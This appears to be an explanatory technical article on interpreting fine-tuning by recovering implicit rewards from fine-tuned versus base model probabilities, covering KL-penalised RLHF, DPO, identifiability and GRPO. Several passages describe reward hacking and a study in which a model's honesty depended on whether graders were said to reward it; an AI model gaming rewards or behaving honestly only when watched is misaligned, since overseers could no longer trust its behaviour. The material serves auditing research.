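# Using reward models recovered from fine-tuned and base model differences to interpret fine-tuning

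## Fine-tuning and the idea of recovering its reward

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model. Developers use it to make a model answer questions instead of merely continuing text, write in a house style, refuse certain requests or program better. The version before a given round of fine-tuning is the base model, even if it went through earlier rounds, and the version after it is the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning makes some responses more probable and others less. Researchers can express these changes as a reward, which is a numerical score for each response. It is the score that the fine-tuned model would be maximising if it also had to stay close to its base model. Recovering this reward is one way to find out what a model learned from fine-tuning.

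A developer or an outside auditor needs such a method when the training data and the reward that the developer used are unavailable or do not tell them enough. Often they are unavailable, because many companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but keep the data private. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives an AI agent a task of this kind. The agent can query both models and study the differences between them, but it has to work out the subject and effect of the fine-tuning without the data. Even public data may be far too large to read. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, has about a million examples of instruction data and about a million more of preference data, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on training language models.

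Complete records can mislead too, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors more and more often. After that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Without anyone intending it, that reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit. Developers applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. Someone who read only the purpose of the reward would have expected a playful style only when users selected the Nerdy personality. Users and staff noticed the goblins,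 and OpenAI could then search its own reward signals and training data, which no outsider could have done.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities:

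$$P(\text{token } i \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. For the same reason, subtracting one model's logits from another's gives the difference in their log-probabilities, up to a constant shared by all tokens at that position.

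The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% has a probability of 2%. Over hundreds of tokens, the product becomes too small for a computer to handle reliably, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, as Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*. This also helps interpretation, because an analyst can split the change in a response's log-probability into the contributions of individual tokens.

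In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model fits this definition. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the text with that token appended as the new situation. The reward is missing. In a game of Go, winning can define the reward, but nothing in a sentence about the colour of the sky determines how many points it should earn.

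### Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and the KL penalty

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of fine-tuning, needs no reward. Developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to assign higher probability to the response tokens, using the prompts only as context.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used to train for qualities that people can judge more easily than they can demonstrate, such as how good a poem is. In the method that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person (now often another model) marks the better one. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number as a score. The reward model is trained so that the gap between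 two scores predicts how often the higher-scoring response is preferred. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73% of the time and a gap of 0 to even odds, however high or low the two scores are. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough training against it will expose its errors. Scores keep rising while quality falls, perhaps because responses have become longer or more flattering. Gaining high reward through features that do not reflect the intended quality is called reward hacking.

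The usual defence is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy in training and averaging their log-ratios. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the base model. Training subtracts this average, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward, so moving away from the base model is worthwhile only if the reward rises by more than the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

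Much current training departs from this recipe. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that some recipes for agents have also dropped the KL penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. For models trained without the penalty, the premise that training balanced reward against closeness to the base model is false. It may still be a tolerable approximation, since Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to keep the model close to its starting point even without a penalty.

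### Reading a change in probability as a reward

Suppose people ask a model to name, in one word, the greatest thing ever. Before fine-tuning, it answers "love" 20% of the time and "freedom" 5% of the time. After fine-tuning, it answers "love" 5% of the time and "freedom" 20% of the time, while it answers "beauty" as often as before.

| Answer | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Ratio | Log-ratio |
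|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom | 5% | 20% | 4 | +1.39 |
| beauty | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| love | 20% | 5% | 1/4 | −1.39 |

The model has changed as though it had been rewarded for "freedom" and penalized for "love". Multiplying each log-ratio by β gives the implicit reward. An analyst who does not know β can still rank the answers correctly, because β only rescales the rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward for every answer to this prompt would not change the comparison, so the reward for "freedom" has meaning only relative to the other answers. Since the calculation uses ratios, an answer whose probability rose from 0.001% to 0.004% would get the same reward as "freedom", although hardly any user would ever see it.

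The percentages are made up, but the two words come from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026). They treated a Llama model as if it were a fine-tuned version of a Gemma model and found "Freedom" and "Love" near opposite ends of the scores. Neither model had been trained from the other. The calculation needs only two sets of probabilities over the same responses, so it produces a reward whether or not training involved one.

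An analyst can also recover a reward less directly, by collecting responses from both models and training a separate scoring model to rate the fine-tuned model's responses above the base model's. The result is a reconstructed reward. The term "recovered reward" covers both this kind and the more direct kind.

### Training reward, change in behaviour, and goals

People who discuss "the reward" of a fine-tuned model can confuse three things: the reward the developers used, the reward that would explain the change in behaviour, and the model's goal, if it has one.

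The training reward is what actually scored the model's responses during fine-tuning. It was a reward model, a checking program, or a weighted sum of signals. Purely supervised fine-tuning has no such reward.

A reward that explains the change in behaviour summarises how two models differ, and the goblin case shows how much it can differ from the training reward. OpenAI's reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature words became more common on ordinary prompts too. An implicit reward computed from the models before and after that training should therefore give those words a bonus on ordinary prompts as well. That bonus would be an error in a reconstruction of the training reward, but it would correctly describe what the training did, which an auditor would probably rather know.

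Goals are harder to identify, because they concern what a model would do in situations that differ from its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right. On those levels, the goals "get the coin" and "run right" explain its behaviour equally well.

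Their own experiment tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it expects a grader to reward. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, graders favoured a certain coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite; the other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour measures how strongly the grader's preferences influence the model. This influence tended to grow during a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In a related test, a late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than an early one's on whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty. When a grader is watching, a model that is honest to earn reward can behave just like one that is honest for other reasons. If two such models came from the same base model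 and gave the same probabilities to every response under those conditions, their log-ratios would also be the same, so analysing those log-ratios could not distinguish the models.

### From taxi routes to language models

Researchers were inferring rewards from behaviour long before they tried to interpret chatbots. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described how to find a reward under which observed behaviour would be optimal. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward. They had in mind both machines that learn skills from demonstrations and natural systems whose reward nobody knows.

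Ng and Russell found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem that remains today. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any observation but explains none. As a rule of thumb, they preferred rewards that set the observed behaviour as far as possible above the alternatives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the problem persists even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data alone does not solve it. A reward is identifiable if the evidence singles it out, rather than leaving several that fit equally well.

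Recovering a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) emphasises. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses an assumption that allows for imperfect behaviour. In its model, the probability of a route grows exponentially with its reward, so routes with equal reward are equally likely. Of all the distributions that match the average features of the observed routes, this one adds no further preferences. The paper applies the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The model's most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The method also estimated a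 penalty, in seconds, for turns and for miles on each type of road. Interpretability researchers would like a similarly readable reward for a language model.

RLHF has a similar exponential link between reward and policy. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the implicit reward and used it to train models directly on preference pairs. They wanted to simplify training. Much of the work that Sun and van der Schaar survey as IRL is also meant for training, since it builds rewards from human data that developers can train on.

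Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied the method to a finished model instead. They present the use of IRL to interpret RLHF-trained language models as new. One motive they give is auditing, since a reward that nobody can inspect may hide opportunities for reward hacking. They fine-tuned small models to write less toxic text, then fitted a scoring model to responses from before and after fine-tuning.

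### What different kinds of evidence can test

Joselowitz and colleagues chose the training reward themselves, so they could compare it with the one they recovered. Controlled tests like this give the most direct evidence of whether a method can find the reward that developers used, but a method that succeeds with small models and one simple reward may not work with large models and a mix of rewards.

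Scoring tests have the more practical aim of measuring how often the implicit reward ranks pairs of new responses as people do. A good result would mean that the log-ratio is informative beyond the training examples. It would not establish what the training reward was, because quite different rewards can rank the same pairs the same way.

Studies of released models, such as the comparison of Llama and Gemma, usually have no known answer to check against. They can show which responses changed most between two models, but any broader interpretation needs support from other measurements. Researchers can create a different kind of known answer by deliberately training a behaviour into a model and testing whether a method finds it. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, examines average logit differences for single tokens, including "cake" in a small Qwen3 model with planted training about baking.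 These tests can measure whether an auditor would have caught the behaviour, even when no reward produced it. To learn about a model's goals, researchers would also have to change what the model has reason to expect, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes.

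## What the mathematics says a recovered reward can determine

When training includes a KL penalty, the reward and the base model together determine one best policy. An analyst who has both the base and fine-tuned models can therefore work backwards to the reward, except for a constant. The derivation is uncontroversial, but it recovers the reward the developers used only if their training reached the best policy, and training can miss it for several ordinary reasons.

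### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $r(x,y)$ for the response's reward. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means an average over responses sampled from $\pi$. The first term is the reward, and the average of the second is the KL penalty. In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues give the solution, which they credit to earlier work in reinforcement learning:

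$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. It becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

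Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out when comparing those responses. This avoids having to compute it exactly, which would mean summing over every possible text.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

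| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × e^reward | Fine-tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.2785 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.3785 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.3430 | 1.23 |

The products add up to about 2.154, and dividing each by that sum gives the fine-tuned probabilities. This policy balances reward against the penalty and nets about 0.77, the most any policy can. Always answering C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a net loss of 0.30. Leaving the base model unchanged would earn 0.5 with no penalty.

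The log-ratios increase by exactly 1 from A to B and again from B to C, as the rewards do, so the differences between rewards can be recovered exactly. The absolute level of the rewards cannot, because rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would have produced the same policy and the same log-ratios. A's reward was zero, and its log-ratio is negative because it lost probability to alternatives with higher rewards, not because anyone penalised it.

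The scale is lost too. If the rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1 and β were 0.5, every value of $r/\beta$ would be unchanged, and so would the policy. An analyst who does not know β therefore cannot tell large rewards under a heavy penalty from small rewards under a light one. Some papers also invert the penalty's coefficient, which can add to the confusion. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as 1/η, so a large η means a small β.

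### Direct preference optimization and equivalent rewards

To train directly on preference pairs, Rafailov and colleagues combined the inverse formula with the assumption that ordinary reward models also rely on, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so substituting the inverse formula for each reward makes the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. This leaves β times the difference between two log-ratios, which is easy to compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until these differences predict the recorded preferences as well as possible. Pairs that the current log-ratios put in the wrong order have the most influence on each update. In the example above, the log-ratios of C and A differ by 2, which corresponds to people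 preferring C about 88% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues define two rewards as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. The paper proves that, if the base model gives every response some probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that equals β times the log-ratio between some model and the base model. This is the member whose normaliser is 1. Log-ratios can therefore represent any reward, up to a difference that doesn't affect preferences or the best policy.

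The same theorem limits what an interpreter can learn. Suppose a developer's reward model added 5 points to every answer to a tax question and nothing to poems. The log-ratios would not show this difference, because the developer chooses the prompts and the policy determines only the responses. An auditor can therefore use the log-ratios to compare answers to the same tax question, but not to tell whether the reward model scored good tax advice above good poems.

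The sign of a recovered reward can also mislead. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that the average log-ratio over the base model's own responses equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. They observed the effect while training a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell, while the gap between them grew. Judging by the sign alone, a reader would conclude that training had penalised the summaries people preferred.

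### What a token's log-ratio includes

Developers often score only complete responses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a reward of zero at every token except the last. An interpreter usually wants more detail, such as which words earned the reward. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, but each token's log-ratio is not necessarily that token's reward.

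A very small language shows why that is a mistake. The base model starts with "a" or "b" equally often. After "a" it continues with "c" or "d" equally often, and after "b" it stops. The response "ac" earns a reward of ln 5, about 1.61, and the others earn nothing. With β at 1, fine-tuning to the optimum gives these probabilities:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
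| ac | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.625 |
| ad | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| b | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The fine-tuned model now starts with "a" 75% of the time instead of 50%, a log-ratio of +0.41. The token gains probability because it is the only way to reach "ac", not because it is rewarded by itself, since "ad" earns no more than "b". After "a", the model writes "c" five times in six, a log-ratio of +0.51, and "d" one time in six, a log-ratio of −1.10. The log-ratio of "b" is −0.69. Adding up the log-ratios in each response still gives the correct differences, with "ac" 1.61 above both "ad" and "b".

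Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues give the general rule. If $s$ is the text before a token and $s'$ is the text after it, then at the optimum

$$\beta\times\text{log-ratio of the token}=r(\text{token})+V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $V$ is the value of a piece of unfinished text, which measures how much reward is still attainable. It equals β times the logarithm of the average of $e^{\text{future reward}/\beta}$ over the base model's possible continuations. In the example, the value is ln 2 = 0.69 at the start, ln 3 = 1.10 after "a", and zero once a response is complete. Token "a" has no reward but raises the value by 0.41. Token "c" has a reward of 1.61 but lowers the value by 1.10, for a net gain of 0.51.

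A version of this rule holds however the fine-tuned model was produced. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that β times the sum of the log-ratios up to a token equals β times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's possible continuations, where $r$ is the implicit reward of the whole response. After "a", the two continuations have $e^{r/\beta}$ values of 2.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1.5, whose logarithm is the same 0.41. The result always lies between the average implicit reward of the continuations and the highest, approaching the average when β is large and the highest when β is small.

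So a high token log-ratio can mean that the token is good, or that it tends to come before something good. In OpenAI's goblin case, the words that introduce a creature metaphor should have gained probability along with the creature words themselves. Function words and openings such as "Think of it as" could rank high in a list of changed tokens even though no reward favoured them.

In some examples, token log-ratios locate the relevant words. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level job to a management position, and computed each token's implicit reward. The two errors stood out, while the rewards of the other words hardly changed. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. They are also favourable cases, because a factual error is confined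 to a few words, whereas a reward for good planning or a persuasive structure would be spread over many tokens.

### Reward shaping and identifiability

Suppose the reward in the small language had instead assigned 1.10 to "a", 0.51 to "c" and −1.10 to "d". The totals for "ac", "ad" and "b" would still be 1.61, 0 and 0, so the best policy would be the same. Comparing the fine-tuned and base models therefore cannot show which reward was used, even though only the second one rewards "a".

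Moving reward between steps in this way is called potential-based reward shaping. It adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each step's reward, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the text so far. Over a whole response, all the added terms cancel except the first and last potentials. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping, combined with multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can rescale and shift the total return of every trajectory but cannot change those returns in any other way.

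The ambiguity is as large as it can be for text, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given point in a response. Any two ways of dividing a response's reward among its tokens are therefore shaped versions of each other, provided every response keeps its total. In a maze, by contrast, several routes can lead to the same square, which restricts how a potential can move reward between steps.

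Economists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar on models of how people choose between discrete options. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general sets of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the reward for actions the optimal policy never takes. This second ambiguity doesn't strictly arise in a language model, because its softmax gives every token some probability, but responses so rare that training never samples them come close. Their probabilities change only because the model generalises from other responses.

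More data of the same kind would not help determine the reward, but different data might. Cao and colleagues show that observing agents with the same reward but different discount rates (how much less they value later rewards) or different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Language models offer little of this variety because adding a token to a text always has the same effect and RLHF typically uses no discount. An analyst can instead make an assumption, for example that the developers scored only finished responses, which assigns the whole reward to the last token. Bayesian methods report a range of plausible rewards instead of choosing one.

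If training reached the optimum, the log-ratios determine the differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt, in units of β, but not how the developers divided that total among tokens.

### An implicit reward exists for any two models

The comparison of Llama and Gemma showed that an implicit reward need not have anything to do with training, and the formula for the best policy explains why. For any two language models that give nonzero probability to the same responses, and any positive β, we can define a reward as β times the log-ratio of the second model's probabilities to the first's. With the first model as the reference, the formula gives the second model as the best policy, with a normaliser of exactly 1. This holds even if the second model is a copy of the first with random noise added to its weights. Swapping the two models only reverses the reward's sign.

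Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues similarly argue that, under mild assumptions, any language model, taken on its own, is the optimal policy for some token-level reward, though this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Finding a reward that fits perfectly is therefore no evidence of optimisation. A simple reward that also predicts changes on prompts the analyst has not yet examined might be evidence, because it could have failed to predict them.

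### How training misses the optimum

The implicit reward matches the training reward only if the fine-tuned model is the KL-penalised optimum. In the example with responses A, B and C, where the model is not that optimum, the true reward rises by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C.

| Training procedure | Implicit reward gap, A to B | Implicit reward gap, B to C |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
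| One gradient step of size 0.1 | 0.045 | 0 |
| GRPO with large groups, β = 1 | 0.63 | 2.04 |
| Two full rounds, with the reference model reset in between | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| No KL penalty, trained to the end | undefined | infinite |

The second row is an extreme case of early stopping. It assumes that each response has its own adjustable logit and that the step follows the exact gradient. The gradient for each response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward, which is 0.5 at the start. C's reward exceeds the average by three times as much as B's, but C is only a third as probable, so their logits rise equally. An analyst who compared the models at this point would conclude that the developers valued B and C equally. In general, stopping early understates the reward for good responses that the base model rarely writes. A real model shares its weights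 among all responses, so the distortion would be less regular.

Longer training does not always help quickly either. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model produces the best response with probability at least 1/6. Basic policy-gradient training, with or without a KL penalty, drives that probability down to an exponentially small value while the average reward keeps rising. Training later recovers, but only after an exponentially large number of steps. Log-ratios computed during the long plateau would give the highest-rewarded response one of the lowest implicit rewards. The construction is deliberately unfavourable and does not show how often the problem arises in practice, although Huang and colleagues expect that it does arise.

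Older experiments also show that real training can fall short of the KL-penalised optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the known reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at every KL distance, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The KL-penalised optimum has the highest reward possible at any given distance, so those PPO runs had not reached it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, report that both PPO and DPO can fail to remove shortcuts that a model picked up in pre-training, and propose a different algorithm that provably learns the KL-penalised optimum.

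Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, aims at a different target even if it runs to completion. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this process settles, leaving aside the clipping that limits the size of each update. With large groups, the result is

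$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{1-\dfrac{r(x,y)-\mu}{\beta\,\sigma_r}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the final policy. No exponential appears. A higher reward still means a higher log-ratio, so the ranking of responses to one prompt survives, but the formula stretches the gaps near the top. That is how equal steps become 0.63 and 2.04 in the table. The standard deviation also varies from prompt to prompt, and with it the effective strength of the penalty, so the same difference in reward can look large on one prompt and small on another.

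The discrepancy comes from two features of GRPO, its division by the standard deviation and its penalty, whose gradient is that of a KL divergence with the two models swapped. Vojnovic and Yun find that correcting both restores the exponential form that RLHF has.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Every other response has a log-ratio of minus infinity, however close its score was to the highest. No real run goes that far, so the log-ratios of a model trained without a penalty depend heavily on when and how its developers stopped training. These log-ratios still describe the change in behaviour correctly, but the training had no β that could convert them into the units of the developers' reward.

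Resetting the reference model does less harm to the recovered reward. Developers who do this periodically replace the model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, which lets training move further in small, well-controlled steps. If every round reaches its own optimum with the same reward and the same β, the log-ratios add up. Two rounds then have the same effect as one round with half the β, and the recovered differences between rewards are twice as large but keep their proportions.

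The sum is harder to interpret when each stage has its own reward. Comparing the final model with the original one then gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

A stage with a small β can dominate this sum even if its reward mattered less to the developers. An analyst who has the model from between the two stages can separate their rewards, but without that model, infinitely many pairs of rewards fit the same sum.

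Recent examples show that these are normal features of training. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training as the typical sequence. Huang and colleagues cite reference resets in DeepSeek's training and in ProRL, a 2025 method, and show that the methods behind the Kimi models reset the reference implicitly. They also find little agreement among leading open models on basic choices, including which objective to optimise. Lambert adds two examples of recipes without a KL penalty, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. A few prominent cases can't establish what share of released models meets the premise. Without a particular model's training recipe, an auditor has no good reason to assume that the model meets it.

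### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

Two papers from 2025 interpret supervised fine-tuning as learning a reward, even though nobody scores the responses. Wang and colleagues start from the general problem of matching the behaviour in a set of demonstrations, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They rewrite this as a search for a reward together with its best policy. For one measure of mismatch between the model's behaviour and the demonstrations, the problem reduces to the ordinary supervised objective of making the demonstrated responses more probable. On this view, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both search over pairs of a reward and its best policy, but use different data to guide the search.

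If supervised fine-tuning worked perfectly, the model would write each response as often as the demonstrators do. Its log-ratio for a response would then be the logarithm of how many times more often the demonstrators write that response than the base model does. If the demonstrators all use British spelling and the base model uses it less, British spelling earns a high reward. The same applies to their other habits and their mistakes. The reward therefore measures what is distinctive about the demonstrations, which may not be what the developers valued.

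In the same derivation, the base model's probabilities are a constant in the supervised objective, so they do not keep the policy close to the base model during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no effective KL penalty. To compensate, they recommend a smaller learning rate, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. In their instruction-following experiments, this helped models that later went through DPO, in one case raising the win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%. The improvement fits their account, although a smaller learning rate could also help for other reasons. Without an effective penalty, training does not determine the β in an implicit reward from supervised fine-tuning, so the analyst has to choose it.

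In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar equivalence with a different method, inverse Q-learning, which recovers a reward from estimates of the total reward expected after each action. They ran supervised fine-tuning on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 examples, and then calculated each token's reward as its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. Further training on these rewards, with the same prompts, produced models that outperformed the supervised ones on instruction-following tests, so the rewards must contain a signal that supervised fine-tuning had not fully used.

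In one illustration, they changed the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to a word problem about overtime pay, and the wrong digit received a low score. Like the altered job summary, this is a single hand-made case. Because they used a halfway checkpoint, the scores describe what the model learned in the second half of its training. Anything it had fully learned by the midpoint would barely affect the scores.

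### Rewards read from a single model

Some recent papers use only one model. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that an ordinary language model's logits already are the quantities sought in inverse reinforcement learning, the expected total reward after each token, and derives a reward from them. The formal connection is sound up to a point. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* establishes a one-to-one correspondence between models that predict one token at a time and models that score whole texts, and shows that this correspondence is a special case of the equation that links present and future value in reinforcement learning.

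Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but changes the values an analyst would read from them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that this arbitrary number corresponds to the shaping potential. Wang and colleagues also interpret logits as expected rewards, and to compare values between positions they must assume that the arbitrary numbers vary less than the values do. Log-probabilities avoid this problem because the softmax cancels any number added to all the logits at a position.

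A larger difference is that a single-model reward also describes what the model learned before fine-tuning. A model's log-probability is, up to a constant for each token, its log-ratio to an imaginary base model that assigns every token equal probability. Relative to that base model, nearly everything counts as learned, including spelling, grammar, common facts and popular phrases. If a fine-tuned model gives "of the" a high probability, a single-model reward scores the phrase highly, even if the model before fine-tuning gave it the same probability. The two-model log-ratio for that phrase would be about zero.

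The single-model reward also has two practical defects, and the remedies for both use a second model. Log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favours short responses. This is one reason Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of an earlier checkpoint. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies a bias towards trivial text when a model's own confidence serves as its reward. Its correction compares a specialist model, fine-tuned on good examples from one field, with a generalist model.

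The base model matters less for some purposes. Yuan and colleagues trained implicit reward models to choose good solutions to mathematics problems, and found that leaving out the base model reduced accuracy little or not at all when they started from a Llama model that had already been preference-trained. But choosing among solutions requires only a ranking, and a model's overall confidence can provide one even if we can't tell which training stage that confidence came from.

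## Controlled tests: reconstructing a known reward from sampled responses

Researchers can test a reconstruction method on a reward they already know. They fine-tune a model on a reward they choose, then sample responses from the base and fine-tuned models. Without using the reward, they fit a scoring model to tell the two sets of responses apart, then compare its scores with the reward. The fitting requires only the text of the responses, so an analyst could use the same method on two models she can query even if she cannot see their probabilities.

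Without a known reward, a poor result is hard to interpret. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) extracted rewards from unscored demonstrations, so they could only correlate those rewards with measures of task quality. The correlation was 0.64 with a standard measure of word overlap for summaries of Reddit posts, but 0.17 with answer correctness for mathematics problems. They suspect the second correlation was low because correctness depends only on the final number, but the extraction may have failed instead.

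### A max-margin reward for toxicity

Joselowitz and colleagues used max-margin IRL, an older approach that looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. Their reward is a linear layer that turns a frozen language model's activation vector for a response into a score. Training compares the two scores in each pair of responses. The loss falls by the gap between them if the fine-tuned model's response scores higher, and rises by twice the gap if the base model's does. They doubled the penalty because they considered preferring a toxic response the worse mistake.

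This loss is unrelated to the exponential formula for the best policy. As written, it keeps falling as the gaps widen, so the size of the scores depends on how long training runs. The scores can rank responses but do not estimate the log-ratio.

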